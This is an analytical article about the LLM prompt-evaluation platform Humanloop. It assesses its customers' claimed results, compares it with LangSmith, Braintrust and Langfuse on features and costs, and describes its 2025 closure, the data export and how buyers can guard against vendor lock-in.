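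In a post about creating lessons, Duolingo confirmed that its language teaching experts write prompts and constantly adjust them. For a Spanish lesson, an expert enters the exercise type and the grammar to practise, the model writes ten sentences, and the expert picks three and edits them. Experts also write the instructions for Lily, a sarcastic teenage character learners can talk to in a video call. Duolingo found that the model often wrote overly complex sentences when one prompt covered both Lily's first question and the rest of the call, so the company gave the first question its own prompt.

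Bozena Pajak, Duolingo's vice-president of learning, described the same change in High Signal's *Duolingo and the Future of Personalized Education with AI*. She said that retraining her team to write prompts and build evaluators was one of the company's biggest breakthroughs, and that Duolingo had invested heavily in internal infrastructure.

None of these accounts mentions Humanloop. Companies often leave suppliers out of public posts, so this is only weak evidence that Duolingo made little use of the platform. Humanloop is therefore the only source linking the linguists' work to its platform, and there is no public record of how many of them used it, for which features or for how long.

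There is even less evidence about Vanta. In *Humanloop is SOC 2 Type II certified*, Habib announced that Humanloop had passed an audit of its data security and thanked Vanta for its help. He quoted Chase Lee, a Vanta vice-president, who said Humanloop's security standards allowed Vanta to "explore" its AI products. Lee's wording suggests that Vanta was considering or trying the platform. Vanta also had a reason to praise Humanloop, which was its customer.

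Vanta is unlikely to have used Humanloop heavily across the company, judging by its later account of its own testing. *The Vanta AI Quality Eval Maturity Model* (Almonte, 2026) describes a review in which most of Vanta's AI teams scored poorly at first, with improvised test sets and inconsistent methods. Teams had also been using different tools. The post does not name Humanloop or date that first review, which may have come after the platform closed, so one team could still have used it well.

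Almonte's post also includes a better-defined result than any in Humanloop's stories. One Vanta feature suggests which documents prove that a company meets a given security requirement. The team tested thousands of its suggestions and found that fewer than 35% were correct. After the next round of changes, 78% were correct. Vanta published this to promote its own product, but readers can see what it measured and roughly how large the test was.

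### Better models, new staff and customers' own tools

In the more detailed stories, subject experts had depended on engineers to change prompts or collect outputs, and Humanloop let them do more of this themselves. In his announcement, Habib quoted Austin Dase, an engineer at the property-investment company Fundrise, who similarly said that business staff could now work independently, which left engineers more time.

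Humanloop very plausibly caused this change, because its web editor would have removed the wait for an engineer even without better models or a growing market. But other software with a similar editor could have had the same effect, so the stories are stronger evidence for buying or building such a tool than for choosing Humanloop.

Results less directly tied to prompt editing are harder to attribute to Humanloop, mainly because language models were improving so quickly. Habib himself told The Cognitive Revolution that when customers moved from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, many saw their user-satisfaction charts jump "almost overnight". Customers could see the improvement in Humanloop's records, but the new model caused it. A customer that adopted the platform and changed models in the same year could easily have confused their effects.

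In OpenAI's *GPT‑4 deepens the conversation on Duolingo*, a Duolingo engineer said that new features had come out faster than they would have before GPT-4. Dixa reported the same kind of gain in Humanloop's publicity, which gave much of the credit to the evaluation platform. Each supplier was promoting its own product, and neither page separates the effect of the model from that of the tools around it.

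Filevine and Gusto also made staffing and management changes that could have affected their results. Filevine hired Connelly shortly before it adopted Humanloop. Gusto first asked every product team to add something with AI, which produced mostly small features. It then created a central team, hired AI specialists and put Kim in charge. A company serious enough about AI to buy an evaluation platform is also likely to hire people and build tools for AI work, so its results might have improved without Humanloop.

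Gusto was in the best position to measure what the platform added. It could have listed the releases its gate blocked, tested them on a new sample of enquiries, and counted how many would have given customers worse answers. Humanloop's story about Gusto describes the gate in detail but does not report how often it stopped a release.

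## Choosing between Humanloop and its rivals, and leaving when it closed

By mid-2025, companies had several alternatives to Humanloop. LangSmith comes from LangChain, a company that began with an open-source project for building applications on language models. Braintrust, a start-up, sells software for evaluating and monitoring AI products. Langfuse is open source, so anyone can download and run its code.

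The table compares Humanloop shortly before it closed with the three rivals in late 2026. The rivals' terms come from LangChain's *Pricing*, Braintrust's *Predictable pricing. Designed to scale* and Langfuse's *Pricing*, except Langfuse's monthly fee, which comes from the price-comparison site Toolradar's *Langfuse Pricing 2026* (2026). Humanloop's terms come from a similar site, CostBench's *All Humanloop Plans & Pricing* (2026). These terms are less certain because CostBench still listed Humanloop as on sale a year after it closed.

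| | Humanloop, mid-2025 | LangSmith | Braintrust | Langfuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing prompts outside the code | Web editor | Prompt Hub and playground | Playground | Stored prompts and playground |
| Running it on the customer's own servers | Add-on to the enterprise plan | Enterprise plan only | Enterprise plan only | Free, with paid extras |
| Cheapest paid plan for a team | By quotation | $39 per user per month | $249 per month, unlimited users | $29 per month, unlimited users |
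| Position in late 2026 | Closed | Independent, valued at $3 billion | Independent, valued at $800 million | Owned by ClickHouse |

All three rivals have raised money or been bought since Humanloop closed. LangChain raised $300 million at a $3 billion valuation in November 2026, in a round led by CapitalG (Dina, 2026). It says that more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith. Braintrust raised $80 million in February 2026 (Axios, 2026), and the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026 (ClickHouse, 2026).

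### Releasing and testing a prompt

Langfuse's release method is very close to Humanloop's. According to Langfuse's *Concepts*, each change to a prompt creates a numbered version that nobody can alter, and teams release or withdraw a version by moving a "production" label. Langfuse also caches a copy of the prompt, so fetching it adds no delay and an outage at Langfuse need not stop the application. Because of the cache, the first few calls after a release may still use the old wording. A server that starts during an outage may have no copy yet, so a careful team would also keep a fallback prompt in its code.

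Braintrust has similar labels for production and staging, but only on its paid plans. Humanloop seems to have limited environments by plan too. *Humanloop Sunsetting* (2025), a sales page from the rival platform Agenta, says that customers below the enterprise plan could deploy to only one environment.

The rivals also offer automatic evaluation and human review, but their limits differ. Langfuse's *Code evaluators* limits each code check to two seconds, with no network access and only the programming language's standard library. This is enough to check a draft's length or format, but not to look up a customer's order. For anything more, a Langfuse user runs the check on its own machines and sends Langfuse the score, much as Humanloop's customers did. Braintrust's free plan allows only one type of human score per project, so the shop's manager could not rate a draft's tone and its refund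 decision separately.

### Tracing agents

Each rival can record the separate steps of an agent's work, as Humanloop did with Flows. In a live application, Langfuse can run an evaluator on one kind of step, such as every search or every call to an outside tool. The shop could use this to find out whether the wrong policy document led to bad drafts.

The larger change since mid-2025 is that the rivals now sell AI agents that look for faults themselves. LangSmith's Engine reads an application's traces, groups similar failures, and proposes changes to the prompts or code. Braintrust's agent, Loop, can run evaluations, write new test cases, and revise a prompt. At Gusto, Kim did part of this work by hand, reading conversations each morning. An agent can read far more conversations, but its proposed fixes need the same offline evaluation as the manager's, preferably on test cases the agent did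 not write.

Engine can also be expensive. LangChain schedules it to run every six hours and estimates that each run costs about $7 to $45. That comes to about $840 to $5,400 over 30 days.

### Self-hosting and ties to one vendor

A company that needed to run its platform privately, as Filevine did, would have to negotiate an enterprise contract with LangChain or Braintrust. But it could install Langfuse without one, because Langfuse publishes its core features under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code freely.

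A company that uses the free version still has to run the database and install updates itself. Code evaluators stay switched off until an engineer sets up a separate service to run them, and those written in Python need Amazon's Lambda service. Langfuse charges for extras such as audit logs and permissions for individual projects. Since the takeover, it has bundled its self-hosted enterprise version with a commercial ClickHouse plan and charged for Langfuse on top of that plan.

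None of these products limits its customers to one framework. Dina reports that even LangSmith works with any framework or model, not only LangChain. The code that records each step is more likely to tie a company to a vendor. Customers who left Humanloop had to replace the Humanloop decorators on their functions. Langfuse accepts records in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for describing what a program did, so customers who use the standard can send their records to another compatible product with less rewriting.

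### What a team would pay

Suppose 20 people at the shop use the platform, 5 engineers and 15 support staff. The application drafts 100,000 replies a month, and each reply involves one search, one model call and one automatic score.

- **LangSmith** would charge $780 for the 20 users. The plan includes 10,000 traces. An older, undated LangChain price list charged half a cent for each extra trace, which would add $450 and bring the total to $1,230.
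- **Braintrust** would charge $249, plus $75 for the 50,000 scores above its allowance. The total is $324 if the records average no more than 50 kilobytes per reply.
- **Langfuse** counts the trace, the two steps and the score as four units per reply, or 400,000 units in all. It would charge $29, plus $24 for the units above its allowance, for a total of $53.

These totals exclude the fees for any model that acts as a judge, and the plans keep records for different lengths of time. LangSmith keeps an ordinary trace for 14 days and charges extra to keep it for 180. Braintrust's $249 plan includes 30 days of storage, and Langfuse's cheapest paid plan gives access to 90 days of records. A shop that wanted to compare this Christmas's complaints with last year's would have to pay more or store the records itself.

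Humanloop's final prices depended on the contract. Agenta, a competitor with an interest in saying so, called them "custom and expensive", and an earlier price list partly supports this. Humanloop's *Build differentiated AI products*, from when the company still sold fine-tuning, listed a team plan at $1,000 a month for up to 50 people and 100,000 records. For the shop, that would have been close to LangSmith's price and about three times Braintrust's.

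### Experts and engineers on one platform

Humanloop claimed to differ from its rivals mainly in letting subject experts and engineers work on prompts together, but this was no longer unusual by the time it closed. *HumanLoop Shutdown* (Pedoeem, 2025), a sales page for the rival PromptLayer, promoted a no-code editor for doctors, lawyers and marketers. Agenta described its mission in nearly the same terms as Humanloop's. Both companies wanted Humanloop's customers and had reason to stress the similarity. But Agenta also conceded that Humanloop's evaluation features were very similar to its own and that, unlike Humanloop, it did not yet version its test sets.

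When news of the closure reached the technology forum Hacker News, the founder of Agenta, a competitor, wrote that Humanloop was perhaps the first company in the field and had set some of its standard ways of working. A competitor had little to gain from saying so, which is a reason to credit Humanloop with influence. But by 2025, buyers could get the same way of working from companies that had learned from Humanloop.

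A buyer can test in an afternoon whether a lawyer or support manager will find an editor usable, which a feature list cannot show. The buyer can ask one such expert to find a bad answer, change the prompt and run the new version on saved cases, without help. Even Humanloop would have failed part of this test for applications with several steps.

The pricing method also affects how many experts take part. The shop's 15 support staff account for $585 of LangSmith's monthly charge, so a manager trying to save money might give accounts only to engineers. Extra users cost nothing on Braintrust's plans or Langfuse's paid ones.

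### Building it in-house

Dixa and FMG both considered writing their own evaluation software but decided against it. A basic version is fairly easy to write. Engineers can keep prompts in Git and test cases in a spreadsheet, and write a script that runs the cases and counts the passes. The harder parts are an editor that non-programmers will use, screens for reviewing answers, and storage for millions of traces. Someone then has to maintain all this as the model providers change their products.

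A small team of engineers who write their own prompts may never need the harder parts. At companies such as Filevine, where lawyers judged the outputs, those parts were much of the reason to buy. As a compromise, a company can run Langfuse's free version on its own servers and write only the features it lacks. No supplier can then shut the system down, but the company could still lose the engineer who maintains it.

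### The closure

Humanloop told its users by email that it had "entered into a process to be acquired" and would close the platform. The Hacker News user BillinghamJ posted the text in *Tell HN*, and it did not name the buyer. The dates below come from Humanloop's customer migration guide and its public announcement, Humanloop (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Humanloop emailed all users | 53 |
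| 30 July | Billing stopped | 40 |
| 13 August | Humanloop announced publicly that its team was joining Anthropic | 26 |
| 8 September | Platform closed and Humanloop deleted accounts and data | 0 |

Fifty-three days is enough time to download files and change a simple application, but it is much tighter for a company with confidential data, which may need weeks to approve a new supplier before it can move anything. Anyone who missed the email and learned of the closure from the August announcement had less than four weeks. Humanloop wrote that it had given as much notice as it could while working through legal constraints. It offered customers help until the last day and said it would contact those with longer yearly subscriptions about partial refunds.

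Humanloop called the deal an acquisition, but Anthropic confirmed that it had not bought the company or its intellectual property, according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*. Mind the Product's *Anthropic buys Humanloop talent, spending on data centres to reach $3 trillion* reported that Anthropic hired the three founders and about a dozen engineers and researchers. The business press calls this kind of deal an acqui-hire.

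A company that buys a product often takes over its contracts and has a reason to keep its users, by running the product or moving them to its own. Anthropic did not buy Humanloop's product, so customers had no successor platform to move to. They had to find another supplier while the people who knew the software best were changing jobs.

There is little public evidence of how customers reacted. The Hacker News post drew few comments, mostly from people at competing companies. Agenta's founder called the news "a bummer" and offered to help customers migrate, and people from PromptLayer, LangWatch and Orq.ai made similar offers. The LinkedIn reactions that BusinessCloud collected came mainly from an investor, a podcast host and executives at other companies, and the critics among them worried about funding for start-ups.

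The migration offers were advertising, although some of the help was real. PromptLayer dated its guide 17 July, the day of the email, and Agenta followed five days later with an offer of free one-to-one support. Customers needed to check the pages' comparisons. Agenta, for example, presented its ability to stay out of the path between an application and its model as an advantage over Humanloop, but Humanloop's customers already had that option.

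### What the export saved

Humanloop supplied a free export program, which an engineer ran with the company's access key. It downloaded:

- every Prompt, Tool, Dataset, Flow, Agent and Evaluator, with all its Versions
- the record of which Version was deployed in which environment
- the Logs, or a chosen part of them
- the test cases and the results of past evaluations.

The files were in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and JSONL, which puts one JSON record on each line. Customers with more than a million Logs had to ask Humanloop for a separate arrangement.

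The export was thorough and kept the material that would have been hardest to replace. A shop would find it much harder to recreate two years of its experts' judgments on real complaints than to rewrite its code. Humanloop warned, however, that customers might need to rearrange the data to suit their next platform. Even if a JSON file described an Evaluator completely, another system would still have to run it.

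Pedoeem's guide was a sales page, but it still listed the work left for customers: copying their prompts into the new product, rebuilding the Evaluators, changing the code that fetched prompts and replacing the calls that recorded results. Any automatic release check that used Humanloop's evaluation command would also have stopped working. Humanloop listed account settings among the things it would delete but not among its exports, so customers probably had to set up their users and permissions again.

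Rebuilding an Evaluator can change its scores without anyone noticing. If the new platform uses a different judge model or formats the conversation differently, the same Version might fall from 89% to 84% even though its drafts are just as good. The shop could detect this by scoring the same saved drafts on both platforms and reading the ones that got different verdicts. After 8 September it could still compare new scores with the exported ones, but it could no longer run the old Evaluator on new drafts.

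### Checks before signing a contract

Funding makes LangChain and Braintrust less likely to go bankrupt, but a larger company can still hire a well-funded start-up's team. Langfuse's sale went better for its users than Humanloop's deal. In *Langfuse joins ClickHouse* (Clemens, Marc and Max, 2026), the founders promised to keep the same plans and said that nothing would change immediately for users. Plans can change later, but Langfuse's licence lets customers keep running the code they already have. A buyer of closed software should ask for a contract that includes a similar right, a minimum notice period and refunds. A private installation like Filevine's protects the data, but the customer may still lose its licence or security updates.

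The buyer should test the export during the free trial by downloading a prompt with its history, a test set and some traces, and loading them into another tool. Braintrust offers automatic export to a customer's own storage only on its enterprise plan. Langfuse says LangSmith also limits its managed bulk export to the enterprise plan, though in a comparison written to win LangSmith's customers. A customer also can't export records the vendor has already deleted. If records are stored for only 14 days, a company that waits for a closure notice will already have lost most of them, so it should copy the useful ones every week.

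A company should also keep copies of its prompts, test cases and evaluator code in its own repository. Experts can keep using the vendor's web editor if a scheduled job copies each released version into Git. Humanloop's .prompt files made this fairly easy, and a customer that had kept these copies could have started migrating on 17 July without waiting for an export.

The application should keep working when the vendor's servers are down. Customers who sent every request through Humanloop had to change their code by 8 September to keep their applications working. Those who called the model provider directly, with a local copy of the prompt, would have lost only their monitoring and editor. An engineer can check this before launch by blocking the vendor's address on a test server, restarting the application and asking it to draft a reply.
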